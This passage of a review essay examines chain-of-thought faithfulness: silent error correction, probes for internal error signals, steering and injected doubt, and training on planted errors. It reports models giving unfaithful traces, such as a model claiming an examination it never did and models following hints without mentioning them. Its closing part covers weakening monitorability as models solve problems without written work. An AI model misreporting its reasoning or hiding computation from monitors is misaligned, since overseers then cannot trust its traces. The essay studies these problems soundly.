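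When asked to redo the errors that the detector flagged, the model fixed at most 12% of them. Stronger or more detailed wording lowered the share to 9% and 6%.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish correct reasoning steps from wrong ones after the model had read them. They built 8,000 examples from GSM8K, each containing a question, the opening steps of its solution, and either the correct next step or a wrong one written by GPT-4o. Probes on the best heads were up to 85% accurate.

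Difficulty can't explain this result, because the question and the earlier steps are the same in both versions. Authorship might explain some of it, because the correct steps came from the dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4o. A probe could partly learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing.

Chen and colleagues then combined the best heads into one confidence score, β, and used it to guide reasoning. The model proposed several possible next steps, and a program kept the one with the highest value of

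λ · β + (1 − λ) · P

where P is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that step, and λ sets the balance. For three Llama 2 models, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 3.7 points over ordinary chain of thought. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model gained 2.3 points on average but lost 1.3 on GSM8K.

When the program chose by score rather than at random, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on one set of word problems rose from 51.6% to 55.7%. This gain is small, like the 1.5-point gain of Yuan and colleagues' probe over random choice, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, an outside program makes the selection, and the model does not correct its own errors. When Chen and colleagues had a model revise its own low-scoring steps, average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

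In one clear case, researchers improved a model's error detection by moving information between its layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave small models solutions in which the same wrong sum appeared twice, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by "16 apples". Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of these cases correctly, although it could calculate every sum. The researchers then added its hidden state at layer 22, where the correct result is available, to layer 1 at the next digit, which raised accuracy by about 81 percentage points.

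With this change, the checking layers could use a sum that normally arrives too late for them, so a signal that is diagnostic in one layer can become causal in another. The model only had to judge whether a finished solution was valid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same change would help a model that is writing its own solution.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Besides selecting attempts, Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of improving the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. They first steered the models away from the probe's error direction ŵ, which is the weight vector scaled to length one:

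h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the hidden state's component along ŵ, and a larger α reverses that component. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8.

Asking the 3B and 7B models to review their solutions and correct any errors lowered accuracy by 3 points for both. Asking for a review only when the answer was wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point. In that case, the 3B model corrected about one in 40 of its wrong answers and the 7B model about one in 30.

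Finally, Yuan and colleagues copied hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an even mixture of the copied states and the new attempt's own lowered it to 0%. Subtracting the error direction in this test raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which they don't discuss. The 7B model's percentages fit a test of only 15 problems, so the gain would be two more correct answers.

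Yuan and colleagues compare their signal to a thermometer because they think it detects errors but can't correct them. Their experiments give only limited support for this, because most of them don't change the error signal alone. Asking the model for a review changes the prompt, and copying a whole hidden state replaces the model's record of the text it has written along with the error signal, so incoherent output is expected.

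Steering does target the signal, but a probe's weights may be a poor choice of direction. Suppose the hidden states of right and wrong traces have averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same spread, described by a matrix Σ. The best linear separator then points along

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

The two groups of hidden states differ on average by μ₁ − μ₀. The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe direction w towards directions with little random variation, which are easy to read but may matter little to the model's later layers. If an intervention along w fails, one along another direction may still work.

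In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, strengthening a feature for multiplication repaired an arithmetic step. That feature is part of the calculation, and an error signal would have to act through features of this kind.

The labels also limit what the experiments can show about silent correction. Every trace labeled wrong ended on a wrong answer, so the signal was present but no successful correction followed. A trace with a silently corrected mistake ends on the right answer, so it was grouped with the traces that had no mistakes, and the probe was trained to treat the two alike.

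### The conflict with the critique vector

Phan and colleagues did change what models wrote by adding a vector, the average difference between runs that recovered from a planted error and unedited runs. Their experiment differs from Yuan and colleagues' in nearly every respect.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they took the hidden states | Last token of the trace | All tokens of the final answer, averaged |
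| What they compared | Wrong answers with right answers | Recovered runs with unedited runs, all with right answers |
| Source of the errors | The models | GPT-5 |
| Direction | Weights of a probe | Difference between averages |
| Models they steered | Two ordinary models | Four reasoning models |
| Change in accuracy on unedited problems | −6 to +4 points | −1 to +5 points on GSM8K and MATH |

The last row resolves much of the conflict. Neither vector changed accuracy by much on unedited problems. The critique vector's large effects appeared on problems with planted errors, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. Steering a model to recheck its work is more likely to help on those problems, because the model can usually do the miscalculated step correctly.

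The critique vector also can't indicate where a model's mistake is, because Phan and colleagues added the same vector at every token, whether the step was right or wrong. The vector may make the model more inclined to doubt, as the words it promotes suggest, but the model still has to find the error. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B also wrongly faulted correct solutions slightly more often. Phan and colleagues suspect that the vector pushes the model to revise sound reasoning.

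This account fits both results. Yuan and colleagues found a signal that a trace is likely to be wrong, but the model doesn't act on it. Phan and colleagues found an intervention that increases checking, but it contains no information about whether a particular step is wrong. A signal that caused corrections would have to both indicate an error and increase checking.

### Stated doubt and inserted doubt

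Doubt that an experimenter writes into the text has a similar effect. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. After every step, the models wrote two percentages, one for the step itself and one for whether the whole solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each trace without seeing the percentages, which gave 2,017 traces with an error the open model had made by itself.

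Models' stated confidence that they were on track hardly changed when they made a mistake. It averaged between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first mistake, and dropped by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in their traces, stated confidence separated correct steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

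Theron then cut traces right after the mistake, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. He did the same after correct steps. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step, marked 95% | After a wrong step, marked 10% | After a right step, marked 95% | After a right step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
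| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low mark helped every model after a wrong step and hurt every model after a right one. Like the critique vector, it signals doubt without identifying the error. Theron concludes that these models are worse at detecting their errors than at acting on doubt. However, even after the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the right step number filled in, at most 43% of continuations reached the right answer.

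If the models had a usable internal error signal, they should reconsider wrong steps more often than right ones. Theron counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate" and found almost no such difference. When the prompt also told models to re-examine their work if the on-track figure fell below 50%, Llama used these words in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one. The figure for Phi-4 was 83.5% in both cases, and for Qwen it was 46.7% and 42.0%. The instruction accounts for some of the similarity, since a model that simply obeyed it would reconsider every step.

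The same counts are rare evidence of recovery from natural errors. When Qwen continued from its own mistake with its original percentages in place, 21.4% of the continuations reached the right answer, but only 1.4% contained any of the listed words, so at least 20% recovered without them. For Llama, the figures were 13.4% and 7.7%. Theron didn't examine how these recoveries happened. In some, a second error may have cancelled the first, or Claude may have wrongly marked a correct step as a mistake. Others may have been open corrections that used words missing from the list, such as "actually". Any silent corrections among them followed steps that Qwen had rated as almost certainly right.

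Theron offers three possible reasons why stated confidence fails. Writing a step may commit the model to it, the model may be unable to judge the step, or it may have an internal error signal that the percentages don't reflect. Yuan and colleagues' probe appears to support the third reason, but its weak results within single problems leave the other two open. Phi-4 has about twice as many parameters as the other models and was no better at monitoring itself.

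A program could connect a probe to inserted doubt, adding the 10% mark whenever the probe flags a step. Theron calculates how often the flags must be correct for this to raise accuracy overall:

π* = (loss after right steps) / (gain after wrong steps + loss after right steps)

For Llama, at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of flags must be correct. The minimum is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. If one step in ten were wrong, a detector with 90% accuracy on both correct and incorrect steps would fall short for Llama and Mistral, because half of its flags would be false alarms.

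### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies follows a natural error from the moment the model writes it to a silent correction. An experiment could do this by combining their methods and starting from mistakes the model made itself. For each mistake, the researchers would find another trace of the same problem in which the model got that step right, which would rule out difficulty as an explanation.

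They would then have the model continue many times from the wrong step and record how often it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. Because all continuations from one point share the same hidden states up to that point, a signal there can't explain why one continuation recovers and another doesn't, but it can explain why models recover more often from some mistakes than from others. For it to do so, a probe on the last token of the wrong step, trained to distinguish wrong steps from right ones within a problem, would have to give higher scores to the mistakes that the model corrects more often.

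Such a link would only be a correlation. To test for causation, the researchers would remove the signal at that one position and let the model continue again, then repeat this with a random direction of the same size as a control.

- If silent corrections become rare only when they remove the signal, and right steps still lead to right answers, registering the mistake does the correcting.
- If the recovery rate stays the same, the model recovers in some other way, for example by recomputing from numbers in the question.
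- If accuracy also falls after right steps or with the random direction, the intervention has merely damaged the model.

Running the same test on errors planted at the same steps would show whether planting accounts for the difference between the two vectors. In the closest existing experiment, Phan and colleagues subtracted the critique vector, and most right answers stayed right. But they subtracted it at every token, and they had computed it from text in which the model had already made the correction.

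## Why corrections go unspoken and what that says about the trace

A model can silently correct the mistake in the pens problem just by writing 96 where the solution needs the number of pens, and the 12 and the 8 in the question make 96 likely. To acknowledge the mistake, it has to interrupt the solution with a sentence such as "the product above is wrong". How likely it is to write that sentence depends mostly on what it learned to write in training.

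### Why a model may leave a mistake unmentioned

People correct errors in worked solutions before publishing them, so a model trained on such text sees hardly any wrong steps followed by a retraction. When the model's own text contains a wrong step, the most familiar continuation is the next line of a normal solution. That line may carry the error forward or, if the question makes the right value likely enough, replace the wrong value without comment. This would help explain why Tsui could shrink a model's blind spot by fine-tuning it on traces with corrections.

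Reinforcement learning adds a different incentive. If a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an admission changes the expected reward only by

P(right answer | trace with the admission) − P(right answer | trace without it)

When the model would have written 96 anyway, the difference is close to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the admission. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point about current methods, which reward neither correct intermediate steps nor putting reasoning into words.

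The unfaithful illogical shortcut is a different flaw, in which a model makes an unjustified leap to a right answer. One Putnam problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without a thinking section, found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the response contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step an obviously invalid deduction.

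Reasoning models took shortcuts less often than ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points, and the difference had the same direction for all three developers in the test. If rewarding only the answer pushed models to hide gaps in their reasoning, reasoning models should have taken more shortcuts. Outcome rewards seem to let models skip an admission without pushing them to do so.

Reasoning models also write "wait" often, although developers typically don't grade the thinking text. The likely reason is that open doubt improves answers, as it did when Tsui inserted a single "Wait". In a more general account from 2025, a sentence appears in a trace because it helps the model write what comes next. The account dealt with hints, such as a remark in the prompt that a professor favours option C. The hint can make each argument for C slightly more likely, but mentioning the professor would not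 help at any step, so the model drifts to C and the trace contains only the arguments.

This account predicts that a model will explicitly retract a wrong value that would otherwise cause further errors, but will correct it without comment when writing the right number is enough. It also implies that a correction without written working can require no more computation than the model can do between one token and the next.

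GPT-4's behaviour fits the prediction less well. A retraction should be more useful when the wrong number appears twice, but *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that GPT-4's recoveries had a visible basis less often in that case than after a single wrong calculation. This is not a clean measure of retractions, because a recalculation without comment also counts as a visible basis. Still, the result suggests that usefulness alone doesn't determine what an ordinary model writes.

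### Training a model to admit mistakes

If models don't state their corrections because their training data contains few retractions, training on retractions should help. David Wu, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues tested this in December 2025 in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, taking the idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because it had little guidance on how to steer back. Its engineers fixed this by artificially shifting the camera's position during training.

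Wu and Kapur's team used three open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They trained one version of each model only on clean solutions and the other on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error appeared as a wrong line, then the words "Ah! I made a mistake", then the right line. In one example, the solution gives 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252 before those words and as 96,252 after them. The training loss skipped the wrong lines, so the model could learn to spot errors without learning to write them.

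Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

The models had learned to admit errors, but mostly planted ones. When the Qwen model continued Sudoku solutions from just after the first error, it admitted 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors that its clean-trained twin had made. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%. The Qwen model did best on multiplication, where it admitted 78% of its twin's errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. It repeated the same wrong line in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct.

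Unrealistic planted errors can't explain the drop. For each of 100 solutions with a natural mistake, the researchers drew 10,000 errors from their generator, and the exact natural mistake appeared among them at least 95% of the time. Planted and natural errors differed in where they fell. The generator placed errors at random, whereas a model tends to err where it gives a wrong line a high probability. There, the wrong line may still be the model's best guess even after it has written an admission. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to check a step without learning to use the result when they redo the step.

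So a model can write the words of a correction without making one. The experiment provides much less evidence about unspoken corrections. Its scoring counts a correction only if it follows the exact admission, so the clean-trained models, which had never seen those words, had almost no chance of being credited with one. The other models never corrected an error without the admission, but in their training data the admission always came between the wrong line and the right one. The models were also very small, and the experiment used two simple tasks. Still, the result is evidence against a shortage of retractions in the training text being the whole explanation.

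### From a silent correction to an unfaithful trace

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, an Oxford-led 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, illustrates silent correction with a toy trace. The question is whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The trace names 2 and 3, gives their product as 6 and their sum as "2 + 3 = 23", and ends with "6 > 5, so yes", using the correct sum without mentioning the error. The paper argues that such a trace is unfaithful.

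1. The trace gives the sum as 23.
2. Someone who followed the trace as written would compare 6 with 23 and answer no.
3. The model answered yes.
4. So the model did not reach its answer by following the trace as written.
5. Some process produced the answer, and the trace leaves it out.
6. A trace is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the answer.
7. So the trace is unfaithful.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their reasoning about such cases as proof by contradiction. They assume that the model reasoned as written, then look for something that could not have happened if it had. The method needs no access to hidden states, and it can show that a trace is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. They measure what they call behavioural faithfulness, meaning that a model's text and answers are consistent with each other, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient for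 the text to match the internal computation.

Premise 5 is doubtful when the model writes out the right step. The banana answer includes the calculation that gives 140, so no hidden process is needed to explain that number. Premise 2 is also doubtful in such cases, because a trace with two values for the same quantity has no single result "as written", and a reader who trusted the later value would get the model's answer.

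The trace still doesn't explain why GPT-4o dropped the equation in step 2. This gives the argument some support, but less than a missing source would, because the trace does show where the answer came from. The argument is strongest when the trace shows no source for the right value, as when Gemini wrote 28 immediately after deriving 22.

The 23 may also be a slip in writing, with two digits put side by side where a 5 belonged. The trace would then be inaccurate at that point, but it would conceal nothing. A reader who relied on the 23 would go wrong under either explanation, but the conclusion about a hidden process depends on which one is right.

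One can also reject premise 6 by arguing that a trace is working space, not a report. Someone doing sums on scrap paper has no obligation to note each mistake. Barez and colleagues list a version of this view among the alternatives to their own, suggesting that on hard tasks the written steps may be part of the computation itself. They accept that this may require judging faithfulness task by task.

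Silent corrections are a problem for the working-space view, though. If the model had used the wrong entry, the later steps should have been wrong too. A silent correction is evidence that the model used something else for this step, such as the question or its own hidden states. Defenders of the view can reject the charge of misreporting, but only by giving up the claim that the model used the wrong line.

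### Omissions and false statements

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend traces against a charge that looks similar. They distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, because a model computes along many paths at once and any written account has to leave most of that out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces that switched to a hinted answer didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced some of those traces with three dots, the answer often changed, so the text had influenced the answer.

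They also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled traces that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked an option.

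This measure is generous, because it rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint at all. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would score about 0.9 at k = 16, but a user normally reads one trace. Still, the measure supports Zaman and Srivastava's modest claim that a missing mention does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful.

Their defence only partly covers silent corrections. A trace that leaves out a hint may contain nothing false, but a silently corrected trace contains a false line with no acknowledgement of the error. Incompleteness may explain the missing acknowledgement, but the 23 would still be wrong if the trace included more.

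When a model recovers from a planted error, this shows that it can do without the step the experimenters changed, not that it did without that step originally. Barez and colleagues propose that if someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to the answer. Recovery from a planted error seems to meet this test, but they explain in the same paper that a model often has several routes to a result, and when one fails another can take over. A model that recovers from a planted 86 may have relied on its own written 96 before the experimenters changed it. This problem doesn't arise with a natural mistake, because the model wrote the wrong value itself in the only run there is.

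### Three meanings of faithful

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. For Yee and colleagues, a trace is faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. They note that a model can recover from an error and still be faithful, for example by announcing the error and explaining the repair. Arcuschin and colleagues ask whether the text matches the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the steps be sound, that the conclusion depend on them, and that they disclose the relevant causes.

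| What happens after the mistake | Valid argument | Match with the process | Sound, causal and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out a new calculation without comment | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| The right value appears from nowhere | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| The mistake runs on to a wrong answer | Not classified | Can be faithful | Unfaithful |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition of faithfulness that Barez and colleagues use. If a model miscalculates, uses the wrong number and writes all of it down, the trace records its reasoning exactly but fails the definition because a step is unsound. They acknowledge that a flawed trace "might actually reflect the model's strategy", which is hard to reconcile with making soundness a condition of faithfulness. Whether the trace matches the process is the more useful test for learning how a model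 reached its answer, though someone checking the answer needs the argument to be valid.

Barez and colleagues also overstate how common the problem is. They write that silent corrections "appear frequently" in multi-step mathematics and later call restoration errors systematic, citing the 2025 workshop version of the work by Arcuschin and colleagues. That does not reflect the negative result, and even the judge's unverified flags were rare. This is more surprising because Iván Arcuschin is an author of both papers. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, but that work planted its errors, so it can't show how common natural silent corrections are.

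Neither paper's main conclusion depends on silent corrections. Barez and colleagues draw on studies of hints, including one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Some models systematically argued for the same answer to both, GPT-4o mini in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking in 0.04%. These results justify the advice not to treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks, whatever the true rate of silent correction.

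### What a reader of a trace may infer

Many people treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers built around chain of thought present it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

A solution with a false step can still reach the right answer. In the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 right solutions contained a false step, and 83 solutions were wrong. If every wrong solution also contained a false step, then 24 of the 107 solutions with a false step, or 22%, reached the right answer, compared with 65% of all solutions. A reader who finds a false step should therefore be much less confident in the answer, but not certain that it is wrong. The next check is whether any later line uses the false value.

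A correct answer doesn't show that the steps are correct. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one. A silent correction also leaves the wrong intermediate value in the text. This doesn't affect someone who marks only the final answer, but a student who copies the method, or a program that extracts a number from the middle of a solution, can pick up the error.

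A model can also revise a value without retracting it. The most practical check is to look for one quantity with two values, such as the 6 and the 7 for the eggs that Janet uses, or a thinking section that ends on $20 before an answer of $18. This works only if both values are in the text. A summary of the thinking may omit one of them, or the model may have replaced a value internally before writing it. Probes on hidden states don't yet solve this problem, because much of their success comes from recognising hard problems.

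How much a reader can learn also depends on how much of the work the model had to write down, and that amount is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved without writing any working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

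OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to solve problems without writing out the steps improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some architectural changes. Neither organisation's finding is about corrections. But a model with this ability can also get past a wrong line in its trace without mentioning it, so a reader can rely most on the written steps when a problem is too long for the model to solve without them.
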